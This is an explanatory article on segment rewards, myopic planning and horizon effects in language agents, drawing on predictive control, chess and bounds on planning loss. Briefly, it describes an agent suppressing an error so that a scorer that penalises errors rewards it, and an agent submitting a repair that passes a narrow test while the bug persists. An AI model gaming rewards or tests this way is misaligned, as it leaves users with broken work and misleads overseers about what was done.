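# Short-horizon segment rewards and the horizon problem in language agents

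## Language agents, rewards for partial work, and predictive control

A language agent is a computer program in which a large language model works through a task in repeated steps. At each step, the model writes text that includes a command, such as a search or a test run, ordinary software executes the command, and the output is added to the model's input for the next step. Such agents repair software, browse websites and answer research questions. Their developers guide them with rewards, which are numbers that grade the work. An agent can receive one reward at the end of the task or a reward after each segment of work. Segment rewards arrive sooner and show more precisely what went right or wrong, but a segment that earns a high reward may leave the agent badly placed for the rest of the task.

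Control engineers face this difficulty when a chemical plant or a heating system has to run indefinitely. They replace the endless planning problem with a series of short ones, a method called model predictive control (MPC). *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) dates the idea to the 1960s and 1970s, and a large body of theory now describes how long the short plans must be and what engineers must add to them. Language agents have a similar problem, which researchers describe in different terms.

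### An agent as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, treats a task as a sequential decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state and transitions to the next state, sometimes receiving a reward. The rule that picks an action in each state is called the policy. The whole sequence from the task prompt to the end is called a trajectory, and the aim is to maximize the total reward over it.

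*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) defines a language agent's state as the task prompt plus the accumulated history of actions, tool outputs and observations. It counts any tool call, reasoning step or final answer as an action. The tools themselves are part of the environment, not the agent.

The number of steps in a trajectory, T, depends heavily on what counts as a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a hard competition problem in mathematics typically takes one turn of 10,000 to 30,000 or more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, typically takes 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens across 20 to over 100 turns, each consisting of a model response and the environment's reply. In a repair of 100 turns, a ten-step plan might cover a tenth of the job if each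 step is a turn, but only half a sentence if each step is a token.

"Horizon" has several meanings in this literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, use it only for the number of decisions that a task requires. They distinguish this from the amount of text a model can take in at once, and from the "time horizon" in reports of AI progress, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a fixed reliability. The planning horizon, N, is the number of steps over which a planner optimises a choice, and it may be far smaller than T.

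### Text that the agent adds and replies that it receives

Some of an agent's transitions are trivial. When the model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models this as a decision process with deterministic transitions and a reward of zero until the model emits its end-of-sequence token. A planner can therefore work out exactly which state a candidate sentence leads to, delete the sentence, and try another from the same starting point. However, Zhang notes that feeding the same text back in does not always restore the model's internal numerical state, so repeated continuations can carry some extra noise.

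*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text actions, which leave the environment unchanged, from actions that query a tool or change the environment. After an action of the second kind, the next state follows a probability distribution, because a web service can time out, a page can change between visits, a program can give a different output on its second run, or a user can reply unpredictably.

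An environment's reply can be unpredictable to the agent even when it involves no chance. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a text adventure in which the agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden. The rules of the game fully determine that reply, but the agent cannot derive it beforehand because its input does not include the map. This is the usual situation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the agent conditions its next action on the history because it cannot observe the environment's underlying state.

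A planner can look ahead exactly only as far as the next tool call. To plan further, it must either use a model to predict the tool's reply or actually make the call, which takes time and may be impossible to undo.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward scores the finished trajectory, for example by whether the tests pass. Such rewards are comparatively easy to collect and stay close to the sequence-level goal that people care about, which is success at the end. However, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes them as coarse and delayed, and they can reward flawed work that happens to end in the right answer.

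GRPO, a widely used training method, assigns credit coarsely. It runs several attempts at the same task and credits every token of an attempt with that attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so every token of a successful attempt receives +0.75 and every token of a failed one receives −0.25. If an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct turns after it also receive −0.25.

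Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and found that outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks lengthen, in both training and evaluation. It is less clear how fast this happens. Zhang gives a rough figure, a signal-to-noise ratio per action about 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one. It is safer to rely on Zhang's warning, elsewhere in the same survey, that no universal multiplier follows from length alone.

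A process reward is a score for an unfinished trajectory or for one of its steps or segments. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to produce such scores. Some PRMs learn from human labels on each step of a solution and others from automatic checks, so their scores measure different things. Zhang regards them all as a way of dividing the credit for an outcome among the steps that led to it. This is easiest in mathematics, where a reader can often check a line of algebra by itself. It is harder to judge a web search, because its value depends on what it returns.

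*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) organises the field around two uses of process rewards. At run time, the model writes several candidate continuations, a process reward model (PRM) scores them, and the system keeps the best without changing the model's weights. The candidates may be whole answers, as in best-of-N (where N is the number of candidates, not the planning horizon), or partial ones, as in beam search, which extends a few high-scoring fragments and drops the rest. In training, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to change the weights. Math-Shepherd, an early system for mathematics, scored each intermediate step of a solution and used those scores as rewards, so the model could learn even when correct final answers were rare.

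Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, makes the same distinction between rewards that change a model and rewards that only guide its output. This distinction matters for the horizon problem because a bad score at run time harms only one trajectory, while a bad score in training can change how the model behaves on every later task.

### Why segments

The designer of a scorer has to choose the size of the pieces it grades. The smallest piece is a token, which may be only part of a word. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compares a token-level reward model with a segment-level one on two sample texts. The token-level model gave high scores to stray letters inside words such as "meditation", and kept rewarding tokens in sentences that repeated earlier ones. The segment-level model gave the repeated sentences consistently low scores. Two samples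 are too few to show how common the problem is.

At the other extreme, a single score for the whole response is as coarse as the outcome reward. Segments lie between the two. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) defines a segment as a contiguous run of generated tokens and describes a trade-off in choosing its length, since shorter segments allow more precise credit but require more computation. If a method judges each boundary by sampling continuations from it, a 10,000-token answer has 10,000 places to sample from when every token counts, and 100 when segments are 100 tokens long. The paper's method can cut after a fixed number of tokens or at points where the chance of success is likely to shift, so a segment need not be a complete thought.

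An environment executes an agent's command only once the command is complete, so a tool call and its reply form a natural unit. A subtask of several calls forms a larger one.

### The value of a state

How good is a half-finished trajectory? The value function, V\*, gives the ideal answer: V\*(s) is the best total reward still obtainable from state s. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure, V\*(s) is the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve from s. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

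$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + V^*(s') \,\big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best next action plus the average value of the state that follows. The reward for action a is r(s,a), the next state is s′, and 𝔼 is the average over possible next states. V\* is zero once the trajectory is over. For appended text, there is only one possible next state, so no averaging is needed.

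Suppose an agent can either edit a program immediately or search the documentation first. Editing always leads to a state worth 0.5. Searching is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0.9 or one worth 0.3. Neither action earns any reward by itself. Searching averages 0.6, so it is the better choice and V\* is 0.6, even though half the time it leaves the agent worse off than editing would.

Bertsekas writes the equation with costs to minimise, as is usual in control engineering, and states that a policy that picks the optimal action in the equation at every state is optimal for the whole problem. This property makes the equation useful, because anyone who had V\* would need to look only one step ahead. But finding V\* exactly amounts to solving the long problem, so practical systems use estimates. V\* also assumes the best possible actions from the current state onward, so the value of a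 particular policy, which may make mistakes later, can be lower than V\* but never higher.

Many authors shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big]$$

A reward k steps away then counts for only γ to the power k. This sets a soft limit on foresight, usually estimated as 1/(1−γ) steps. For example, in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to run a simulated tomato greenhouse in five-minute steps. They set γ to 0.995, which gives a limit of 200 steps, or roughly 16 hours. A reward 200 steps away still has about 37% of its full weight, and later rewards count for less. They would have preferred no discount, but used one because total rewards over long periods vary so much that training becomes unstable.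 MPC usually has no discount, and V\* means the undiscounted value unless stated otherwise.

### One cycle of predictive control

In *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024) ran model predictive control (MPC) in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana from January to March 2023. The house has an electric heat pump and, for when the pump cannot keep up, resistance heaters that use much more electricity to produce the same heat. The controller repeats the same cycle every hour.

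1. It reads the latest indoor temperature and power use and downloads a weather forecast.
2. It predicts how much heat the sun, the appliances and the occupants will add.
3. It computes the best schedule of temperature settings for the next 24 hours, using a fitted equation for how the house warms and cools. "Best" means the lowest sum of energy cost, a charge for peaks in demand and a price on discomfort.
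4. It sends the first setting to the thermostat and drops the other 23.
5. An hour later it starts again from the temperature that the house has actually reached.

A rough model is enough because the system keeps replanning. When the forecast is wrong or somebody opens a window, the system uses a new measurement to correct the plan within the hour. On average across the tests, the system cut daily heating energy by 19% (95% confidence interval 13 to 24%) and used the highest stage of backup heat 83% less often.

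The engineer setting up such a controller must choose the planning horizon, which in this house is N = 24 steps. How far ahead the controller plans also depends on the length of each step. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a heating controller with N = 48 and 15-minute steps, which plans only 12 hours ahead despite the larger N.

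The Indiana controller's objective has no end value, a term that scores the state in which the plan stops (control engineers, who work with costs instead of rewards, call it a terminal cost). The objective covers only 24 hours and gives no credit for heat still stored in the house at the end. This does little harm, because temperature differences fade quickly. In the fitted equation, a difference of one degree shrinks to 0.8 degrees after an hour and to less than 0.01 after a day, so an end value could hardly change the first setting, which is the only one sent to the thermostat.

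Tomatoes take 40 to 60 days to develop, but the greenhouse model requires so much computation that van Laatum and colleagues limited their plans to one hour (N = 12). A one-hour plan counts the full cost of heat and light but leaves out most of the fruit they help produce. The researchers call such controllers myopic. To correct for this, they added an end value that penalised plans whose final state was far from the one the trained policy would have reached. On 25 weather records not used in training, the combined controller performed 80% better than plain MPC with the same one-hour horizon. The end value can't account for all of this improvement, because the controller also had a hard limit on where its plans could end and could fall back on the policy's own plan. Each simulation also covered only a single day. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states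 the general aim, which is for the end value to approximate V\*. The value error, ε, is the largest difference between the two over all states.

Finally, the engineer chooses the commitment length, the number of planned steps to carry out before planning again. The house example uses one. *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (2010) calls this the "classical" case and studies controllers that carry out several steps. One reason to do so is an unreliable network. If messages may get lost, it helps to send the machine a whole sequence that it can follow until the next message arrives. For robots that run on large neural networks, computing time is another reason. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) compares commitments of 5 and 20 steps. Shorter commitments correct drift earlier but spread the computing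 time for each plan over less movement. Frequent replanning also creates more joins between separately generated plans, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out.

| Symbol | Meaning | Also written |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of steps in the whole trajectory | |
| N | planning horizon: number of steps over which a planner optimises a choice | H, L, ℓ |
| V\* | best total reward still obtainable from a state | J\*, when it counts costs |
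| ε | value error: largest difference between an estimated end value and V\* | |

The same machinery applies beyond physical plants. Bertsekas points out that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, has the same architecture. It searches over the next moves, then uses a trained neural network to evaluate the position where the search stops. A language agent also solves a chain of short problems when it writes several candidate segments, keeps the one with the best process reward and continues from there. But it has no fitted equation for how a website will respond, and no assurance that early mistakes fade as they do in a well-heated house. When does a chain of short optimisations serve the long-term goal, and do control theory's answers apply to agents?

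## When the best next segment is not part of the best sequence

An agent that writes several candidate segments and keeps the best needs a rule for "best". The simplest rule counts only the reward earned inside the segment. From state s, it picks the segment g with the highest expected reward R(s,g) and ignores the state in which that segment ends. An agent that follows this rule is myopic, because it optimises over a shorter horizon than the goal's and takes no account of what comes later. The rule that serves the whole task adds the value of the end state, s′:

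$$\text{myopic: } \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,g)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{best: } \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,g) + V^*(s')\big]$$

The formula on the right is the Bellman equation with a whole segment in place of a single action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave this substitution a formal basis by treating a course of action that lasts several steps as one "option". The actions within an option can depend on how the environment responds along the way.

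### A patch or a test

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes, and a coding agent can start in one of two ways. It can catch the error so that the crash no longer appears. This earns 0.8 immediately, but it makes the cause harder to find, and the best later reward is 0.1. Or it can write a test that reproduces the bug. This earns only 0.3, but the agent can then check every attempted repair, and the best later reward is 0.9.

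| First segment | Segment reward | Best later reward | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Write a test | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |

The myopic agent patches. Even flawless work afterwards can't recover the missing 0.3, because the 0.1 already assumes the best possible continuation.

These numbers are invented, and real tests often help less. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, prompted four models to write new test files or to avoid writing them. The number of repairs each model completed changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant.

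A test's value also depends on what it covers. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tests from three specialised generators. The agent fixed 71, 71 and 73 of 100 bugs with these tests, and 74 with tests it wrote itself. They then built an agent that writes tests for each behaviour the bug report asks for and runs them under a debugger to diagnose the fault. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, its solve rate was 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points higher than those of the agents they compared it with.

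### The loss, segment by segment

To find the loss over a whole task, split the trajectory into K segments. Segment k starts in state s_k, earns R_k and ends in state s_{k+1}. The value at the start of the task equals the sum of the drops in value from each segment to the next:

$$V^*(s_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big[\, V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_{k+1}) \,\big]$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The last value, V\*(s_K), is zero because the task is over. Subtracting the total reward from both sides gives the loss identity:

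$$V^*(s_0) - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R_k \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big[\, V^*(s_k) - R_k - V^*(s_{k+1}) \,\big]$$

The shortfall from the optimum is therefore the sum, over all segments, of the value at the segment's start minus its reward minus the value at its end. The symptom patch contributes 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3.

When the environment's replies involve chance, a lucky reply can make a single term negative. In the earlier example, the loss from searching the documentation is either 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 or 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, which averages zero. No choice can have a negative average loss, because V\*(s_k) is the highest achievable average of reward plus end value.

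This result is a form of the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, prove a version for any learning algorithm, in which the expected loss equals the sum of the losses of all the actions taken. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) carries out the same cancellation with an arbitrary value function in place of V\*, though the sum then measures the shortfall from that function's estimate instead of from the true optimum.

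The identity compares each segment with the best possible one, whether or not the agent proposed it. If the model never proposes writing a test, the patch still loses 0.3, and no ranking of the candidates can prevent that loss.

### When the myopic choice costs nothing

A myopic choice g loses nothing to an alternative h if its lead in reward is at least as large as h's lead in end value:

$$R(s,g) - R(s,h) \;\ge\; V^*(s'_h) - V^*(s'_g)$$

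The patch's reward is 0.5 higher and its end value is 0.8 lower, so choosing it loses 0.3. If the inequality holds against every alternative in every state the agent reaches, ranking segments by their own reward picks the same segments as ranking them by reward plus V\*, and the myopic agent is optimal.

The simplest case is a task in which no segment's end state affects later prospects, such as labelling a batch of unrelated support tickets. A shared limit on time or tokens breaks this independence, because a segment that uses more leaves less for the others. A task with only one decision, called a contextual bandit, always meets the condition. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) describes contextual bandits as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one.

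Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, found a wider class of problems that a planner can solve one period at a time. Sobel's main conditions are:

- each period's reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action;
- the next state depends on the action but not on the current state;
- the best one-period choice can be repeated forever.

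Under these conditions, an action affects the future only through the state's part of the next reward. A planner can add that effect to the action's own reward and solve the same small problem every period. So Sobel's "myopic" solution can count one consequence of the end state that the myopic segment objective leaves out. *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* later showed by example that the conditions need strengthening. Coding does not meet even the original conditions, because the result of an edit depends on the existing code.

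### What agents leave behind in real code

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the end state of earlier work affects later tasks in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three successive changes to real Python projects and gave agents each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code for the earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents solved the later task 5.6 percentage points less often from their own code than from the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass.

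This shows that end states affect later work, but not that the earlier segments were myopic choices. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks, and the disadvantage was concentrated in those cases. When the agent-written code passed all of those tests, agents did about as well starting from it as from the developers' code. An accurate reward for the earlier task would therefore have been lower for the work that caused trouble later. Reward and end-state value agreed, at least on average and over three fairly small changes.

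A conflict between the best next segment and the best sequence is more plausible when an agent designs a whole program and has to build on that design later. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and extend them over three to eight stages. One program is a code search tool that begins with Python, adds JavaScript and C++ at the second stage, and adds Go, Rust and Java at the fifth. Hard-coding the rules for Python is enough for the first stage but leads to rewrites at the second and fifth.

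The best agent passed 14.8% of all stages. Because each stage repeats the earlier tests, one early mistake can make the agent fail every later stage. The agents never continued from someone else's better design, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from their own early choices.

### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programmers met a related problem, which Berliner (1973) called the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Programs of the time searched a few plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and then scored the resulting position, largely by counting pieces. They usually searched further only to follow captures.

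Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives an example with a three-ply search in which Black's pawns are about to win White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, a black pawn advances and traps it. The program instead finds a line in which White pushes a pawn, Black captures it and the bishop then retreats. The search ends there. The pawn advance that traps the bishop is not a capture, so the program never examines it and scores the bishop as saved with the loss of only a pawn. On the next move the threat remains, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to postpone it again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, turning a large lead into a hopeless position.

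Berliner also described a "positive" horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one position, White can push a pawn at once and trade it for a knight. Two quiet bishop moves would instead force the pawn's promotion to a queen, which is worth far more, but the program takes the knight because it doesn't search deep enough to find that gain.

Agents that work by segments have the same cut-off, because nothing after the last scored step influences the choice. The premature pawn push is the closest match to the symptom patch. The delaying moves are similar to suppressing an error that will return in a later segment, which can raise the current segment's score if the scorer penalises error messages.

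Unlike the myopic segment objective, a chess program assigns a value to the position where its search stops, and its mistake about the bishop comes from getting that value wrong. Chess moves are also permanent, while a coding agent can often restore an earlier version of its files. If undoing a segment reduces total reward by c, the end state is worth at least V\*(start) − c. The loss from choosing that segment is then at most c, as long as the segment's own reward isn't negative. This bound doesn't apply when the agent can't undo the segment, for example because it has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

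A model may write out future moves without using them to choose its next move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models playing four-in-a-row, a game similar to noughts and crosses. They extracted every move that the models considered in their written reasoning, then tested which formula best predicted the moves the models played. For every model, a formula that scored only the position immediately after a candidate move predicted better than one that used the whole written search. An earlier study of human players found the reverse. The analysis needed complete reasoning traces, so it covered models such as DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have overtaken.

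### Failures that resemble myopia

The loss identity measures how much each segment lost but not why. Myopia and several other faults produce similar trajectories, but variations on the patch-or-test example can distinguish myopia from the rest.

With sparse reward, the agent lacks information. If it receives no reward until the task ends, both opening segments score zero. An agent that learns from the total reward still has the right objective, and with enough attempts it will learn that the test is the better start. If the patch instead scores 0.8 and the test 0.3, more attempts only make a myopic learner more certain that the patch is better.

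An agent that discounts gives later rewards less weight. If the later reward arrives k steps after the segment reward, writing the test is the better choice when 0.3 + 0.9γᵏ is greater than 0.8 + 0.1γᵏ, which requires γᵏ to exceed 0.625. With γ = 0.99, the agent writes the test if the later reward is up to 46 steps away and patches if it is 47 or more. A myopic agent patches even if the later reward is one step away.

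An agent can make a good choice and later forget it. It writes the test, but by turn 80 the record of it has dropped out of the model's input, and the agent submits a repair without running the test. Restoring the record fixes this, but it wouldn't help a myopic agent, which patches even when it has all the relevant information in view. Forgetting can't explain the gap in the code experiment by Pan and colleagues, because every task ran in a fresh session, whichever code it started from.

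If the reward itself is wrong, looking further ahead doesn't help. Guo and colleagues describe a bug in Django, a web framework, that made Chinese characters unreadable both in an editable form and on a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form. The agent repaired the form, passed the test, and submitted its work with the read-only page still broken. Perfect planning to the end of the task would have led to the same result if that test were the only source of reward.

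Finally, an agent may make the right choice but carry it out badly, such as by writing a test that calls a function that doesn't exist. These mistakes vary between attempts, whereas a myopic agent prefers the patch every time. They can also make long tasks fail even when the agent isn't myopic. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, only about 37% of trajectories succeed.

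In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the first choice by forcing it and leaving everything else alone. Their agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts. Some links were "myopic traps", which score well immediately but lead away from the answer. When the researchers forced the correct first link, agents that chose one step at a time did as well as agents that looked ahead. When they forced a trap, both kinds of agent failed. The main cause of failure was therefore the first choice rather than later mistakes. The default model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so current agents may fall into such traps less often.

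### Longer segments

One possible remedy is to score longer segments. If a single segment covers both the opening move and the repair that follows, the agent compares 0.9 with 1.2 and writes the test. But the agent still ignores rewards that come after the longer segment ends. Suppose that, after writing the test, it can make a quick repair for a total of 1.2 or a more general one for 1.1. The next feature request is then worth 0.2 after the quick repair and 0.9 after the general one. The myopic agent chooses the quick repair and finishes with 1.4 instead of 2.0. Similarly, scoring the first two stages of the code search tool together would account for the problems that hard-coding causes at the second stage, but not at the fifth.

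Chess programmers tried this remedy too, and some programs extended their preferred line by another two plies. Berliner objected that the extra plies expose a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two, and he concluded that moving the horizon was not an adequate cure. In 1992, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect, in an encyclopedia article quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki. Still, searching deeper has helped a great deal in practice. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, tried a modern engine on a position that had fooled programs in 1983, and the engine won easily with a thousandth of a second per move.

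Only a segment that reaches the end of the task removes the boundary altogether, but a planner then has far more sequences to compare. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 sequences over five steps and 10¹⁰⁰ over a hundred. A single score for a segment that long is also just an outcome reward. The alternative is to keep the segments short and add an estimate of V\* at the end of each one.

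## Adding a value for where the segment ends

Suppose an agent plans N steps ahead and scores each plan by the rewards inside it plus V\* of the state in which it ends. Such an agent loses nothing compared with one that plans to the end of the task. To see why, substitute the Bellman equation into itself, first for V\*(s₁), then for V\*(s₂), and so on for N steps:

$$V^*(s_0) = \max\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + V^*(s_1)\big] = \max\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + r_1 + V^*(s_2)\big] = \dots = \max\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t + V^*(s_N)\Big]$$

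The last expression is the short planner's objective, so the best short plan earns V\*(s₀) on average if the choices after it are optimal. This holds for any N, including N = 1.

The first condition is that if the planner discounts, the end value needs the factor γᴺ, and V\* must use the same γ as the rewards inside the plan. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) note in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* that a mismatch turns the short problem into a different one. The second condition is that when replies are unpredictable, a plan of several steps must be a set of rules for responding to them, as Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) explain in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*. A fixed list such as "search the documentation, then apply repair A" undervalues the search, because the agent can't use what it finds.

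### How much error the right choice survives

In the patch-or-test example, exact end values reverse the myopic choice, because the test's total of 1.2 beats the patch's 0.9.

In practice, end values are estimates. The worst case is an estimate that is too high for the patch and too low for the test. If both errors are 0.14, the patch scores 1.04 and the test 1.06, so the agent still writes the test. If both are 0.2, the patch scores 1.1 and the test 1.0, so the agent chooses the patch. The agent will choose correctly as long as each error is below 0.15, half the 0.3 gap between the true scores.

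The same reasoning limits the loss from any single choice. If no estimate is off by more than ε, a segment can rank above a better one only if its true total is at most 2ε lower. So one choice loses at most 2ε, and it loses nothing if every alternative is more than 2ε worse than the best segment. An error that raises all the end values equally doesn't change the choice, provided that none of the candidate plans finishes the task.

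Errors that differ between states are more dangerous than their average size suggests. A planner picks the highest total, so it tends to pick states whose estimated value is too high. Lowrey and colleagues warn that maximisation can exploit errors in this way.

### The discounted bound

A long task contains many such choices. Lowrey and colleagues give this bound on the total loss, in terms of the discount factor γ:

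$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^N \varepsilon}{1-\gamma^N}$$

Over the first N steps, the agent loses at most 2γᴺε, because the error is in the end value, which the discount multiplies by γᴺ. The same argument applies to each later segment of N steps, with the bound multiplied by another factor of γᴺ each time. Summing the series 2γᴺε(1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + …) gives the formula.

However, the proof doesn't match the controller the paper describes, which carries out only the first action of each plan and then plans again. The proof assumes that the agent carries out all N steps it planned.

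For replanning at every step, the standard argument starts from an observation that Bertsekas also makes: planning N steps ahead is the same as planning one step ahead with a better end value, the one obtained by planning the other N − 1 steps. Each of those steps shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, leaving γᴺ⁻¹ε. The known bound for one-step planning is 2γ/(1−γ) times the error, so the result is:

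$$\text{loss when replanning every step} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^N \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and N = 5, the first formula gives 38.8ε and the second gives 190ε, compared with 198ε for one-step planning. Looking five steps ahead therefore improves the guarantee very little by itself. Almost all of the improvement from 198ε to 38.8ε comes from choosing a fifth as often.

A job that an agent can put off shows that the gap between the two rules is real. Suppose the job takes ten steps and is worth 1 if the agent starts now. The only penalty for waiting is the 1% discount per step. The end values are exact except that the estimate is 0.006 too high four steps into the job and 0.006 too low five steps in. The agent plans five steps ahead. If it starts now, the plan ends five steps into the job and scores 0.994. If it waits one step and then starts, the plan ends four steps in and scores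 0.996.

An agent that carries out the whole plan waits once, starts the job and loses 0.01. An agent that replans after waiting finds itself in the same state as before, so it keeps waiting, never starts the job and loses the full 1. The first formula allows a loss of only 0.23, so it can't hold for this agent, while the second allows 1.14.

The difference is large in the paper's own experiments. In one, a simulated humanoid robot replans at every step with γ = 0.99 and N = 64. For these settings, the printed formula gives 2.2ε, and the formula that covers replanning gives 105ε.

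### Tasks without a discount

The main objection to both formulas is that agent tasks usually have no discount. A repair that passes its tests at step 100 is worth as much as one that passes at step 10, but discounting it back to the start with γ = 0.99 would reduce its value to 37%. As γ approaches 1, the denominators approach zero and the bounds grow without limit, so the formulas provide no guarantee at γ = 1.

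A finite task needs no discount, because errors can do harm only a limited number of times. Suppose the task lasts T steps and is divided into K = T/N segments of N steps each. In each segment, the agent predicts exactly where every plan leads, finds the best-scoring one, and carries out all of it. The state must include the number of steps left, or the agent could put off its work with no apparent penalty.

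The loss identity from the previous section adds up what each segment loses. Each choice loses at most 2ε, except the last, which loses nothing because its plan reaches the end of the task and needs no estimate. The total is therefore:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\,(K-1) \;=\; 2\varepsilon\Big(\frac{T}{N}-1\Big)$$

For T = 100, N = 5 and ε = 0.02, there are 20 segments, and the bound is 2 × 0.02 × 19 = 0.76. If the only reward is 1 for success and the agent could succeed every time, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 24%, even though no estimate is off by more than two percentage points. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the error would have to stay below 0.0026 in every state where a plan might end.

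If the agent replans at every step, T − N of its choices depend on an estimate, because its plans reach the end once N or fewer steps remain. Each of these choices can lose up to 2ε, so the bound on the total loss is 2ε(T−N). In the example this is 3.80, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planning horizon N | Largest loss, whole plan carried out | Largest loss, replanning every step |
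|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 3.60 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

*Both columns assume T = 100 and ε = 0.02.*

This kind of loss can also build up without a discount, as in the example of the job that an agent can put off. If each wait reduces the job's value by 0.03, and the two errors are 0.02 each and both favor waiting, then waiting once before starting looks 0.01 better than starting now. An agent that replans at every step will wait each time, and after 30 waits it has lost 0.9.

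These are worst cases. The agent loses 0.76 only if 19 choices in a row each include a segment about 0.04 worse than the best one, and the errors lead the agent to pick it every time. If only three choices in the task are that close, the loss is at most 0.12.

In one respect, though, the bound is too low for language agents, because it assumes the planner considers every possible plan. An agent compares only a handful of candidates written by a model. If the best candidate falls short of the best possible segment by up to δ each time, the bound grows by Kδ. With δ = 0.01 and 20 segments, it rises from 0.76 to 0.96.

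### Why replanning can still be better

A weaker guarantee doesn't mean worse performance, because both bounds assume that the agent's predictions are exact. They leave out the benefit of replanning, which corrects for wrong predictions, as it did in the heated house.

Replanning can help even when the predictions are exact, because each new plan looks one step further ahead. Suppose the best-looking five-step plan leads into a dead end that only becomes visible at the sixth step. An agent that carries out the whole plan discovers the dead end only when it gets there, while one that replans after the first step sees it with four steps of the original plan left and may be able to avoid it.

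There is also a condition under which replanning at every step doesn't let the losses build up. Grüne and Rantzer (2007), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, study systems without chance or discounting that a controller must steer to a target. Their condition is that, in every state near the target, some action lowers the end cost by at least the cost of taking that action. In terms of rewards, for an estimated end value V̂:

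$$\hat V(s) \;\le\; r(s,a) + \hat V(s') \quad \text{for some action } a$$

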